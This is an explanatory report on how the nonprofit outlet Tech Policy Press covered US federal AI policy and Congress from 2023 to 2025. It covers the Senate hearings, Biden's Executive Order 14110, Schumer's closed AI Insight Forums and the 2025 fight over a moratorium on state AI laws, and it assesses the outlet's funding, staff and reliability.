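# Tech Policy Press's coverage of US federal AI policy and Congress, 2023 to 2026

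## What Tech Policy Press is and how it covers Washington

Tech Policy Press is a US nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. It publishes news reports, analysis, opinion, transcripts and podcasts, and has covered federal efforts to regulate artificial intelligence since the first big hearings of 2023. It is aimed mainly at people who work on policy, including officials, lawyers, researchers, advocates and other journalists.

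Tech Policy Press began as Protego Press, a nonprofit that Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded and incorporated in Texas. Their own money and small donations from individuals covered most of the startup costs. Jones now chairs the board, and Hendrix is chief executive and editor. Hendrix spent over a decade at The Economist, mostly on the business side judging by his titles, and then ran NYC Media Lab. He also teaches at New York University's engineering school and sits on the board of editors of Just Security, a law and security site, according to his author page there, *Justin Hendrix*.

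Tech Policy Press says it aims to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", so it promotes a cause as well as covering a subject. Its list of concerns starts with concentration of power and also includes labor, privacy, geopolitics, racism and elections.

### Who pays for it

Tech Policy Press publishes its funders by year but not the amounts. As of late November 2026 it had listed none for 2026.

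| Year | Grants and donations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Omidyar Network (for research on the security of encrypted messaging apps), Knight Foundation |
| 2023 | Reset.tech |
| 2024 | Reset.tech, MacArthur Foundation, Knight Foundation, Ford Foundation, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, DuckDuckGo |
| 2025 | Reset.tech, MacArthur Foundation, Knight Foundation, Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, DuckDuckGo |

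An Emerson Collective fellowship also supported Hendrix's work on the outlet in 2022. Most of these funders are large foundations. DuckDuckGo is the only technology company among them, and its search engine competes with Google, which is relevant to the outlet's coverage of antitrust.

Tech Policy Press states that it "retains full authority over its editorial content", that it makes editorial judgments without regard to donors, and that accepting a grant does not mean it endorses anyone. It also discloses that it occasionally publishes people whose employers share funders with it.

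### Who covers Congress

The staff is small. The late November 2026 masthead consists of four staff editors (Hendrix, managing editor Solana Larsen, deputy editor Ramsha Jahangir and assistant editor Ashley Faler) and three contributing editors (Dean Jackson, Amber Sinha and Mark Scott). Scott works part-time from Europe, as Hendrix (2025) explained in *Mark Scott Joins Tech Policy Press as Contributing Editor*. A fellowship program adds outside reporters and writers each year.

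Two people important to coverage of Congress are no longer on that list. Ben Lennett, who co-wrote the monthly roundup of US policy, was managing editor from March 2023 to June 2026, according to the author note under Lennett (2025), in *Call for Contributions*. Cristiano Lima-Strong came from The Washington Post, where he wrote the tech policy newsletter, and had earlier covered congressional tech debates for Politico. Roush (2025), in *Media News*, reported his hiring in February 2025. His author page, Tech Policy Press' *Cristiano Lima-Strong*, still listed him as senior editor in August 2026.

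Neither replacement has Lima-Strong's years of experience reporting on Congress. Hendrix announced Larsen's arrival on August 26 (2026, *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press*). Larsen lives in Berlin and edited Mozilla's Internet Health Report and the citizen media site Global Voices. Faler joined in March 2026 after a career in communications at federal agencies and nonprofits (Hendrix, 2026, *Tech Policy Press Welcomes New Assistant Editor, Tech Reporting Fellow*).

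Tech Policy Press is seeking a US editor to "shape and drive" its US coverage, preferably someone with experience of Congress, the White House and the courts. In its job advertisement, *US Editor*, the outlet asks applicants how they would cover the country in 2027. Roush (2026) posted the vacancy on December 3 in *Tech Policy Press seeks a US editor*, and applications are open until December 15. The newsroom that covers the next Congress will therefore be slightly different from the one that covered the fights of 2025.

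### The formats, and how far to trust each

Most Tech Policy Press articles are labeled "Analysis" or "Perspective." The site's *Contributor guidelines* define Analysis as evidence-based context on a policy debate, and Perspective as commentary with a clear opinion about what should happen. A Perspective piece is good evidence of what its author wants, but its other claims are weak evidence unless the linked sources support them.

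The "Analysis" label can mislead readers because it sounds like the newsroom's own work, but the guidelines also invite outsiders to submit analysis. *Unpacking the Public Health Turn in Internet Regulation* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) carries the label and is by an outside contributor. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026), also labeled analysis, is a digest produced by Digital Policy Alert, an independent database. Readers need to check the byline and author note to know whose work an article is.

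Staff reporting is strongest when it relies on public documents that readers can check. Early in 2026, for example, Hendrix used the Department of Homeland Security's published inventory of its AI systems to report that deployments had increased 40 percent in half a year.

Hearing transcripts are the strongest evidence the outlet publishes, but only of what a senator asked and what a witness answered, not of whether the witness was right. They usually appear long before Congress prints its official record. On the podcast, which Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), a directory of civic technology projects, lists as *The Sunday Show*, guests chosen by the editors have room to explain their own claims at length.

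Tech Policy Press also publishes trackers and compilations, which gather many people's statements on one page. It kept a tracker on Senator Schumer's closed AI forums in 2023 and compiled reactions to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. After the November 2026 midterms, it began tracking the technology investigations that incoming committee chairs have promised. These pages save a researcher days of work, but the promised investigations may not happen, and the entries are a selection. Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, rightly described the outlet's collection of victory speeches as "a sample".

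Hendrix also writes a newsletter every Sunday, which mixes a digest of the week's articles with his own view of events.

Tech Policy Press' *Republication policy* lets anyone reprint the text of most articles for free, as long as they give credit and make no substantive changes, so an article that appears on two sites is still one source.

### The monthly roundup

The US roundup is the closest thing the outlet has to a continuous record of federal technology policy, and people outside the newsroom write much of it. Rachel Lau and Shirley Frame, the first two authors in 2026, work at Freedman Consulting, a policy and strategy advisory firm. A note at the top of each edition discloses that they work with "leading public interest foundations and nonprofits on technology policy issues". The other authors are on the outlet's staff. Lennett was the only staff author of *January 2026 US Tech Policy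 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), and by the summer the staff authors were Hendrix and Faler.

The note is a real disclosure, but it names no clients. The roundup has a regular section on civil society, where foundations' grantees naturally turn up. Nothing suggests that a client has bought a mention, but readers can't tell whether any group in that section is paying the authors' firm.

The edition for July 2026, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, is typical in its build:

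- Three opening paragraphs on the month.
- A lead story, in this case AI security, with a summary and a reading list.
- Twenty short items under the headings White House, agencies, Congress, industry, civil society and courts.
- A list of 37 bills, with sponsors and numbers. Newly introduced bills also get a line on their purpose, and bills that advanced get a note of the committee's action instead.

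Only three of those 37 bills had advanced past introduction, each by winning committee approval. That ratio is normal for Congress, where most bills fail, but the list gives each bill about the same space, whatever its chances of passing.

The one-line descriptions are also thin. They appear in quotation marks and read like the formal statement of purpose at the head of a bill. In the lead story, for example, Lau and colleagues cite Axios in reporting that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) before release. The list leaves out the testing and includes only that the bill would "improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents" linked to AI.

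Much of the lead story also relies on reporting by the Financial Times, Bloomberg, The Information and Reuters, which it credits. The roundup mentions a petition by AI company employees twice, once with more than 1,000 signatures and once with more than 1,100. These are minor problems in a monthly digest, but they mean the roundup works best as an index, and its claims are worth checking against the original sources.

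The reading lists vary widely in how much they draw on other publications. In January 2026, all six articles on the federal budget came from other publications, while all nine on the scandal over sexualized images from xAI's chatbot Grok came from Tech Policy Press.

### Why a reader might suspect a slant

Someone who works for an AI company or prefers light regulation has reasons to be wary of the outlet. Its mission commits it to a movement, and its money comes largely from foundations that also support advocacy on technology. It does not pay contributors, which probably means more of them are people employed by universities and campaign groups who have a case to make.

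The opinion pages also publish writers who openly take sides. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, Marwick (2026) read the midterm results partly as a vote to curb "the power of the tech oligarchy". In *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, Lenhart (2026) complained of lobbyists for "the billionaires whom voters just rebuked".

The editor's views don't fit neatly on a scale from less regulation to more. In September 2026, in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, Hendrix (2026) treated a run of AI security incidents as serious and wrote of the effects of releasing such products "without constraints". He also described AI executives and developers as "expressing their vivid imaginations" about what might come next. He seems to want the companies constrained, but doesn't seem to trust them much to describe the danger. A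 reader worried mainly about catastrophe from advanced AI might find the outlet unsympathetic for quite different reasons than a lobbyist would.

The outlet responds mostly with procedural rules. Opinions belong to their authors, contributors must disclose any affiliation or funding that bears on their subject or could seem to, and donors get no say. The roundup also carries the industry's case. Its July 2026 edition had four civil society items and seven industry items, including a letter from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others opposing restrictions on AI models that anyone can download.

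These rules deal fairly well with hidden interests. They do less about selection, since a disclosure form can't show which drafts the editors turned down or who never thought of sending one. A slant in the opinion pages would not by itself make a transcript or news report inaccurate, and the accuracy of each has to be checked against the documents.

### How federal law gets made, briefly

Much of the coverage concerns the difference between an executive order and a statute. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote and can take effect at once, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly, as happened to President Biden's main AI order. A president can use an order to direct the Justice Department to sue a state over its AI law, but not to repeal that law.

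To become law, a bill needs a majority in both the House and the Senate and then the president's signature. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the Senate, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 members to end debate.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. These majorities are large, but they fall short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and far short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) concludes that new AI legislation will have to be acceptable to President Trump.

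Budget reconciliation, the main way around the 60-vote hurdle, lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by simple majority. Senate rules restrict these bills to matters that affect the budget, so anyone who wants to add another policy has to tie it to money. House Republicans tried this in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) described as "tucked into" the House budget bill.

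Bills usually start in congressional committees, which also hold hearings where members question invited witnesses in public. At its best, a hearing puts facts and commitments on the record, though it doesn't change the law. Lenhart argues that many hearings now fall well short of that because committees have little more than half the staff they had in the early 1990s and can't do the research a serious investigation needs.

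Before introducing a bill, its sponsors may publish the text for comment as a discussion draft. The draft has no bill number, and neither chamber can pass it until a member formally introduces it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A headline about a draft can look much like one about a law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) helps readers tell the difference by including the word "draft".

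Overriding state law in this way is called federal preemption. The Constitution puts valid federal law above state law, so Congress can bar states from regulating some matter, and courts can strike down a state rule that conflicts with a federal one. Proposals differ in how many state laws they would displace, for how long, and what federal rule, if any, would replace them. A moratorium, for example, can stop states from enforcing their laws without putting a federal rule in their place, so a politician can consistently support a national AI standard and vote against a moratorium.

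## 2023 and 2024: hearings, Biden's order and Schumer's closed forums

Congress spent much of 2023 learning about AI in public hearings and private meetings. Tech Policy Press published what people said at the hearings and, after the private meetings, asked participants what they had said. During this period, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main federal action on AI at the time. The outlet did less original reporting on the order than on the meetings.

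### Hearings on the record

One Senate Judiciary subcommittee held three of the year's AI hearings. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, led it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on May 16. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of that hearing went up the same day, labeled a "rush transcript", with advice to check quotes against the video.

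On July 25, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the subcommittee that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of that session gives the company's name as "philanthropic" and "Andro" in the sentences that introduce this warning, so a search of the page for "Anthropic" misses the sentence about the company's own study of the danger. The transcript also quotes Blumenthal as fearing "human extension", where he evidently meant "extinction".

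The September 12 hearing was the closest to legislation. Blumenthal and Hawley had just circulated a framework for a law that would require companies developing high-risk AI to get licenses, create an independent oversight body and make companies liable for harm. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Gabby Miller, the outlet's staff writer in 2023 and 2024, published the full exchange the next day in *Transcript* (Miller, 2023). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked for licenses and an independent agency. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality". Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the senators that audits and certifications were half measures, which companies turn into box-checking.

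The government took more than a year to print its own version, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). It includes the witnesses' prepared statements and their written answers to later questions, and corrects errors such as "the AI g e is already out of the bottle". The opening statements otherwise match closely in the two texts. Both have Smith calling for "safety breaks", presumably meaning "brakes", on AI that runs the power grid.

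The outlet's transcripts are usable, and their errors are mostly ones a careful reader can spot. They are valuable mainly because readers can use them to hold people to what they said. Smith asked for licensing under oath on a Tuesday. He and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due at Senator Schumer's first closed forum the next day, and nobody outside that room can look up whether either company took the same position there.

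Hendrix (2024) kept up the practice with *Transcript*, a record of the subcommittee's September 2024 hearing published the day after it took place. The witnesses included former insiders such as William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Its heaviest duty fell on companies building the largest models. In section 4.2, he gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously help someone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that could evade human control.

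The companies had to report:

- their training plans and how they protected the training from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to find dangerous behavior.

It is hard to know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce set its own technical conditions. The reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

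These were duties to inform the government. Section 4.2 did not let Commerce stop a company from training or releasing a model, so it was much weaker than the licensing Smith had endorsed seven weeks earlier.

Most of the rest of the order assigned tasks to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) got 270 days to write guidelines on safe development and red-teaming, aimed at "promoting consensus industry standards". The Department of Energy was to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security got a new advisory board and a study of AI and weapons. The White House science office had to draw up a screening system for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and agencies funding life sciences would then require their grantees to buy from suppliers that used it. The screening system itself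 could only "encourage" the sellers, but the government can set conditions on its own grants, so a president can use them to work around the lack of a statute.

The text of Biden's order shows its limits. Its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, an existing law about national defense supplies. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies, so Biden could only "encourage" them to act. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, said understaffed agencies were left to carry out presidential roadmaps because Congress had failed to legislate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

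Tech Policy Press published its news report, *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!* (Miller, 2023), on October 31, covering the order together with an international code of conduct and a British summit. Miller's summary relies on CNBC's outline and MIT Technology Review's takeaways, and it leaves out the compute threshold. But it includes the best short statement of the order's weakness, from Schumer: "All executive orders are limited in what they can do". In the monthly roundup, *October 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup*, Patlan and Lau (2023) wrote that NIST would develop standards to help ensure that AI tools are safe before the public gets them. This is a bit misleading, because a reader could easily take the standards for a test that companies had to pass.

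The outlet followed with two analyses on November 1. Hendrix (2023), in *White House Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS*, argued that one could read the order primarily as a national security document. Just Security co-published the article as *Biden's Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS*. The order's text supports this reading well. The duties its safety section puts on AI developers and cloud companies rest on defense and emergency powers, while its principles on workers and civil rights mostly state what the administration would seek to do.

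In the other piece, *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, DiResta and Willner (2023), both then at Stanford, looked at what the order did about content integrity and found much of the order promising. On that subject, the order mostly asked Commerce to report within 240 days on ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated material.

Other outlets covered the mechanics of Biden's order as well or better. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), published in TIME, covered experts' unanswered questions about how the order would work in practice. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarized the order for the law and security site Lawfare.

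The reactions in Tech Policy Press were also rather one-sided. Everyone Miller quoted on the order welcomed it. Patlan and Lau quoted two civil rights leaders who welcomed it while asking for more, and linked to statements from eleven other organizations. Opposition to the order was limited to one sentence, in which Senator Ted Cruz called it "a retreat in U.S. leadership".

### Rebuilding the closed forums

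Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, argued in June 2023 that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast. He and three other senators, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich, instead invited experts and executives to nine AI Insight Forums. The first, on September 13, drew Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and more than 65 senators. The senators were not allowed to ask questions, and reporters could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the format a "terrible precedent".

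*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is the outlet's most original work on Congress in this period. Miller began this public record of the meetings on September 21 and kept adding to it until December 8. She started with the guest lists and opening statements from Schumer's office, then added guests' written statements and interviews with people who had attended. The page included a request for participants to send in materials.

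| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Guests | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening session | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 | 43 |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 | 58 |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses | 16 | 74 |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 | 92 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | 108 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 127 |
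| 8 | December 6 | Risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 144 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 | 165 |

Miller's running attendance totals, 108 after six forums and 127 after seven, match her lists. Attendance for the full series comes to 165. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Amanda Ballantyne of the union federation AFL-CIO each attended twice, so 163 different people took part.

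By Miller's count, 44 of the first 108 forum guests, or 41 percent, came from industry. That made industry the largest group but not a majority, although critics later called the forums industry-dominated. Nearly 40 guests came from civil society and 14 from academia. The first and most famous forum was more lopsided, with around 60 percent of guests from big technology companies. Thirteen of the first 127 guests came from unions, five of them at the workforce session.

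The categories are loose, though. Miller counted think tanks and unions as civil society in her tally after six forums. Her breakdown of the fourth forum adds up to fourteen people, while her list has sixteen. Her numbers show that the forums included people from different kinds of groups, but they aren't precise enough to settle disputes over a few percentage points.

In interviews, several guests at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the time. The sixteen guests had two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant who wanted to discuss bias in lending, said she ran out of time to raise her hand again. But Julia Stoyanovich of New York University thought the guests were more concrete than Biden's order, which was two days old and hardly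 came up.

Nearly everyone Miller quotes from interviews worked for a university, think tank, advocacy group or union. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, seems to be the only one employed by an AI company. Readers therefore learn what executives said in the room largely from other people, including people who disagreed with them. Executives may well have declined to talk, but the gap is large, and it matters most for the sessions where guests clashed.

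#### Forum eight: the probability of doom

Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking each of the seventeen guests to state, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that he didn't much care about the exact number, and that the odds of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) and Russian roulette (about 17 percent) were all "unacceptably high". Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally wary of regulation, declined to give a figure. She put the risk in the same range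 as other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question. The threat is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", he told Miller, because the senators were deciding what would happen, not forecasting it like the weather. He has a point, since any estimate depends on what governments do next. But lawmakers still have to judge how much burden a safeguard justifies, and it helps to know how large the risk would be without it. Bourgon's answer avoids this difficulty, at least for those who accept that the risk is anywhere near his range.

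Russell also said that several guests put their p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. The claim is hard to check because Miller doesn't name those who said zero or quote any of them in reply. The guests with money at stake included Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's Aleksander Mądry, and the investors Martin Casado and Andrew Ng, but without a transcript, readers can't tell who said what.

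Guests spent part of the rest of the session debating whether this was the right danger to discuss. Okezue Bell, president of the youth group Fidutam, said many guests thought that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would help prevent larger harms later. Some raised the theory that companies talk up the danger to win rules that shut out competitors, but guests told Miller that the group quickly rejected it. Russell wanted more time on solutions. He thought people were entitled to be skeptical of the risk only if they knew how to solve the problem, and nobody had claimed to.

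#### Forum nine: national security

That same day, 21 guests met to discuss military and intelligence uses of AI. They included the chief executives of Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI and Shield AI, all of which sell to the military. Miller called the forum "perhaps the least balanced" of the nine forums, with two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers.

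A month earlier, she had used a broader definition that would also include think tanks, and at least three guests came from think tanks. Her point still holds, since few people in the room had a reason to argue for restraint.

Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in about 450 words of opening remarks, then questioned Schmidt first. According to Miller's sources, Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more government money. Matthew Biggs, the union's president, objected to their talk of "big bets" and wanted strict oversight of billions in public spending. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who co-founded the consultancy WestExec, told Miller that nobody was proposing to adopt AI "willy nilly" and that the discussion was about how to scale it up quickly and responsibly.

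The civil liberties groups made their strongest argument in their written statements. Both pointed out that the government's AI safeguards, including those in Biden's order, exempt much of national security, so the rules are weakest where a mistake could do the most damage. Miller includes this argument, although by her account the forum spent little time on it.

National coverage had declined by then. Miller listed seven outside articles about the first forum, six about the second and none about the last two, though she made her final update only two days after those. Senators' interest seems to have faded as well, since only two besides the hosts came to any part of the doomsday session.

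### The roadmap and its critics

The forums' four hosts published their conclusions in a 31-page roadmap on May 15, 2024. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorted its contents into funding, proposed legislation and further study, mostly in the roadmap's own words. The roadmap is cautiously worded, with many requests that committees "consider" or "explore" something. On Schumer's question about doom, it asks committees to define artificial general intelligence better and assess how likely and how dangerous it is.

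The roadmap's best-known proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense. Miller and colleagues' summary omits the figure. A day later, three critics cited $32 billion in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) without mentioning that it was annual. Someone who read only Tech Policy Press could have thought it was a one-time sum.

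Miller and Hendrix collected twenty statements, at least eight of them from people who had attended a forum. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said the closed process had removed public benefit and corporate accountability. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against concentrated power in AI, called the forums "a stalling tactic". Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" only three times, two of them in the appendix.

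The roadmap did include substantive recommendations on civil rights, contrary to the claim by Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law that it was completely devoid of them. It recommended that committees find gaps in how existing law covers AI, let regulators get the information they need for enforcement, and require testing or explanations for high-risk uses where necessary. Two digital rights groups, Access Now and Public Knowledge, welcomed its support for a comprehensive federal privacy law. The critics have a stronger case when they say that the roadmap committed nobody to any of this.

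Of the twenty statements, only Omaar's and one from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, were plainly favorable. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, liked much of the plan but objected to its attention to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". Nobody complained of too little attention to those risks, although the forums had included people who might have. The introduction mentions praise from IBM, but no AI company has its own entry. Tech Policy Press discloses on the page that one critic, Courtney Radsch, sits on its board. "Mostly disappointment" is a fair headline for the statements collected, but advocacy groups supplied most of them.

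The senators had a reasonable case. Schumer said he would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", and that committees with expertise in each area could turn the roadmap into bills as they were ready. Young said he heard less disagreement over the government's role than he had expected. Even Cynthia Lummis, a Republican who had expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger", said she learned a lot. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge thought educating senators was worthwhile in itself, though low attendance later on weakens that argument.

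Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, said after the second forum that the important part would come when senators started "putting pen to paper". By May 2024 she found the committees' work slow and diffuse.

### One bill since the forums

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act had about as good a chance of passing as any AI bill. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for election law, introduced it in September 2023 with Hawley, Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Susan Collins. It would ban using AI to make materially deceptive content that falsely depicts federal candidates in political ads.

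Miller followed the bill, which Microsoft had just endorsed, through Schumer's fifth forum on November 8. Schumer promised to make elections a priority, and later that month he gave AI legislation a timetable of "months, not days, not years". Klobuchar said the bill still needed more sponsors before her committee could take it up.

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute also argued at the forum that existing laws cover many of the bad things people might do with AI, and worried that labeling rules could apply even to something as harmless as automatic captions. Hewitt feared that someone would clone his voice to frighten Black voters away from the polls. As Miller describes the bill, it wouldn't cover that, because Hewitt is not a candidate.

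Klobuchar's committee approved the bill in May 2024, on the day the roadmap came out. The full Senate never passed it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its sponsors introduced a new version, which had still not advanced by August 2026. That version will also lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

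## January to July 2025: Trump's reversal, the state law moratorium and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a short replacement, making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order gave White House officials 180 days to write an action plan (Roll Call, 2025). In *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, for the Associated Press, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) noted that the order didn't name any existing policy that was holding the industry back.

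Tech Policy Press gave Trump's reversal little coverage. Its main account seems to be a few lines in *January 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2025), which led with the brief shutdown of TikTok. The revocation of Biden's AI order shares a single bullet point with the revocation of more than 70 of his other orders. Another bullet point, on the January 23 order, confuses the review of what agencies had done under Biden with the separate task of writing a new strategy. It describes "an action plan to suspend or revise actions" and omits the deadline, so readers could not tell from it that a national AI strategy was due in July.

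The roundup's summary is neutral in tone, but its reading list is less so, because all three articles came from Tech Policy Press and one was titled *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*. Lawfare's coverage was quicker and more specific. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) came out on January 21 and covered what the revocation undid, including the government's arrangements for testing frontier models.

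### Ten years, inside a budget bill

The outlet covered the moratorium on state AI laws much better. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing on May 8. He asked four technology executives whether they would back either a ten-year "learning period", in which states would hold off on comprehensive AI laws, or "some form of federal preemption". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wasn't sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me".

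*US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the other executives agreed. This is slightly imprecise, because Cruz had offered two different things and Altman endorsed only a version of the second. The other executives included Microsoft's Brad Smith, who had asked the Senate for licensing and an independent agency in September 2023.

Three days after the hearing, House Republicans published budget text that would stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on May 14. Hendrix's article from that day is probably the outlet's most useful report on the subject, because it explains where the idea came from and how it got into a budget bill. In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period" that would have limited new federal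 mandates as well as state ones.

The ban was in a section that funded commercial AI for federal computer systems. Hendrix, citing Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explained that this placement let Republicans argue that conflicting state laws would interfere with federal purchases. Representative Jay Obernolte made that argument in committee. He also said, "No one wants this to go on for ten years," and that Congress should pass its own AI law.

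The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) covers both sides fairly and notes a late exemption for laws that carry a criminal penalty. It mistakenly says Representative Russ Fulcher is from Indiana rather than Idaho. On the podcast three days later, *Will a Moratorium on State AI Laws Advance in the US Senate?* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025), Lima-Strong pointed out that the exemption might encourage states to criminalize AI harms. He also predicted that if the moratorium failed, Republicans would try again in another bill that Congress had to pass, which they did that November.

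### The arguments, and one important "and"

Supporters of the moratorium said that fifty sets of state rules would burden developers, especially small ones. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), published by R Street, makes this case most fully. Bills pending in New York and Illinois would each have imposed separate reporting rules and regular outside audits on developers. Google can pay for that, but the costs add up for a startup. Frazier and Thierer also argued that general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still protect people.

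Opponents said the ban would remove state protections without replacing them. *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived* (Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph, 2025) quotes forty state attorneys general, who wrote that the bill "does not propose any regulatory scheme to replace or supplement" state laws. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute added that most of these laws were narrow, such as the laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography in two-thirds of states.

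Supporters of the moratorium often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in early 2025, but this is weak evidence of a burden because most bills never become law. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an essay first published in Lawfare, grants that premature regulation can do lasting damage. But Bullock found that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers, so the supporters' fear was about future burdens.

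Bullock also has the stronger argument about precedent. Frazier and Thierer point to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. But Bullock notes that states kept most of their other aviation law, including airport zoning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise concluded that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area.

Both sides said publicly that ordinary consumer and civil rights law should still apply to AI, but they disagreed about whether the bill would allow this. The outlet's best material on the dispute is *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), a set of eight invited comments. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, thought the test was simply whether a law singles out AI. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports replied, in effect, that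 the bill protected general laws only if they treated AI like other systems with "comparable functions". That condition is hard to apply to realistic deepfakes and self-driving cars, which have no obvious non-AI equivalent.

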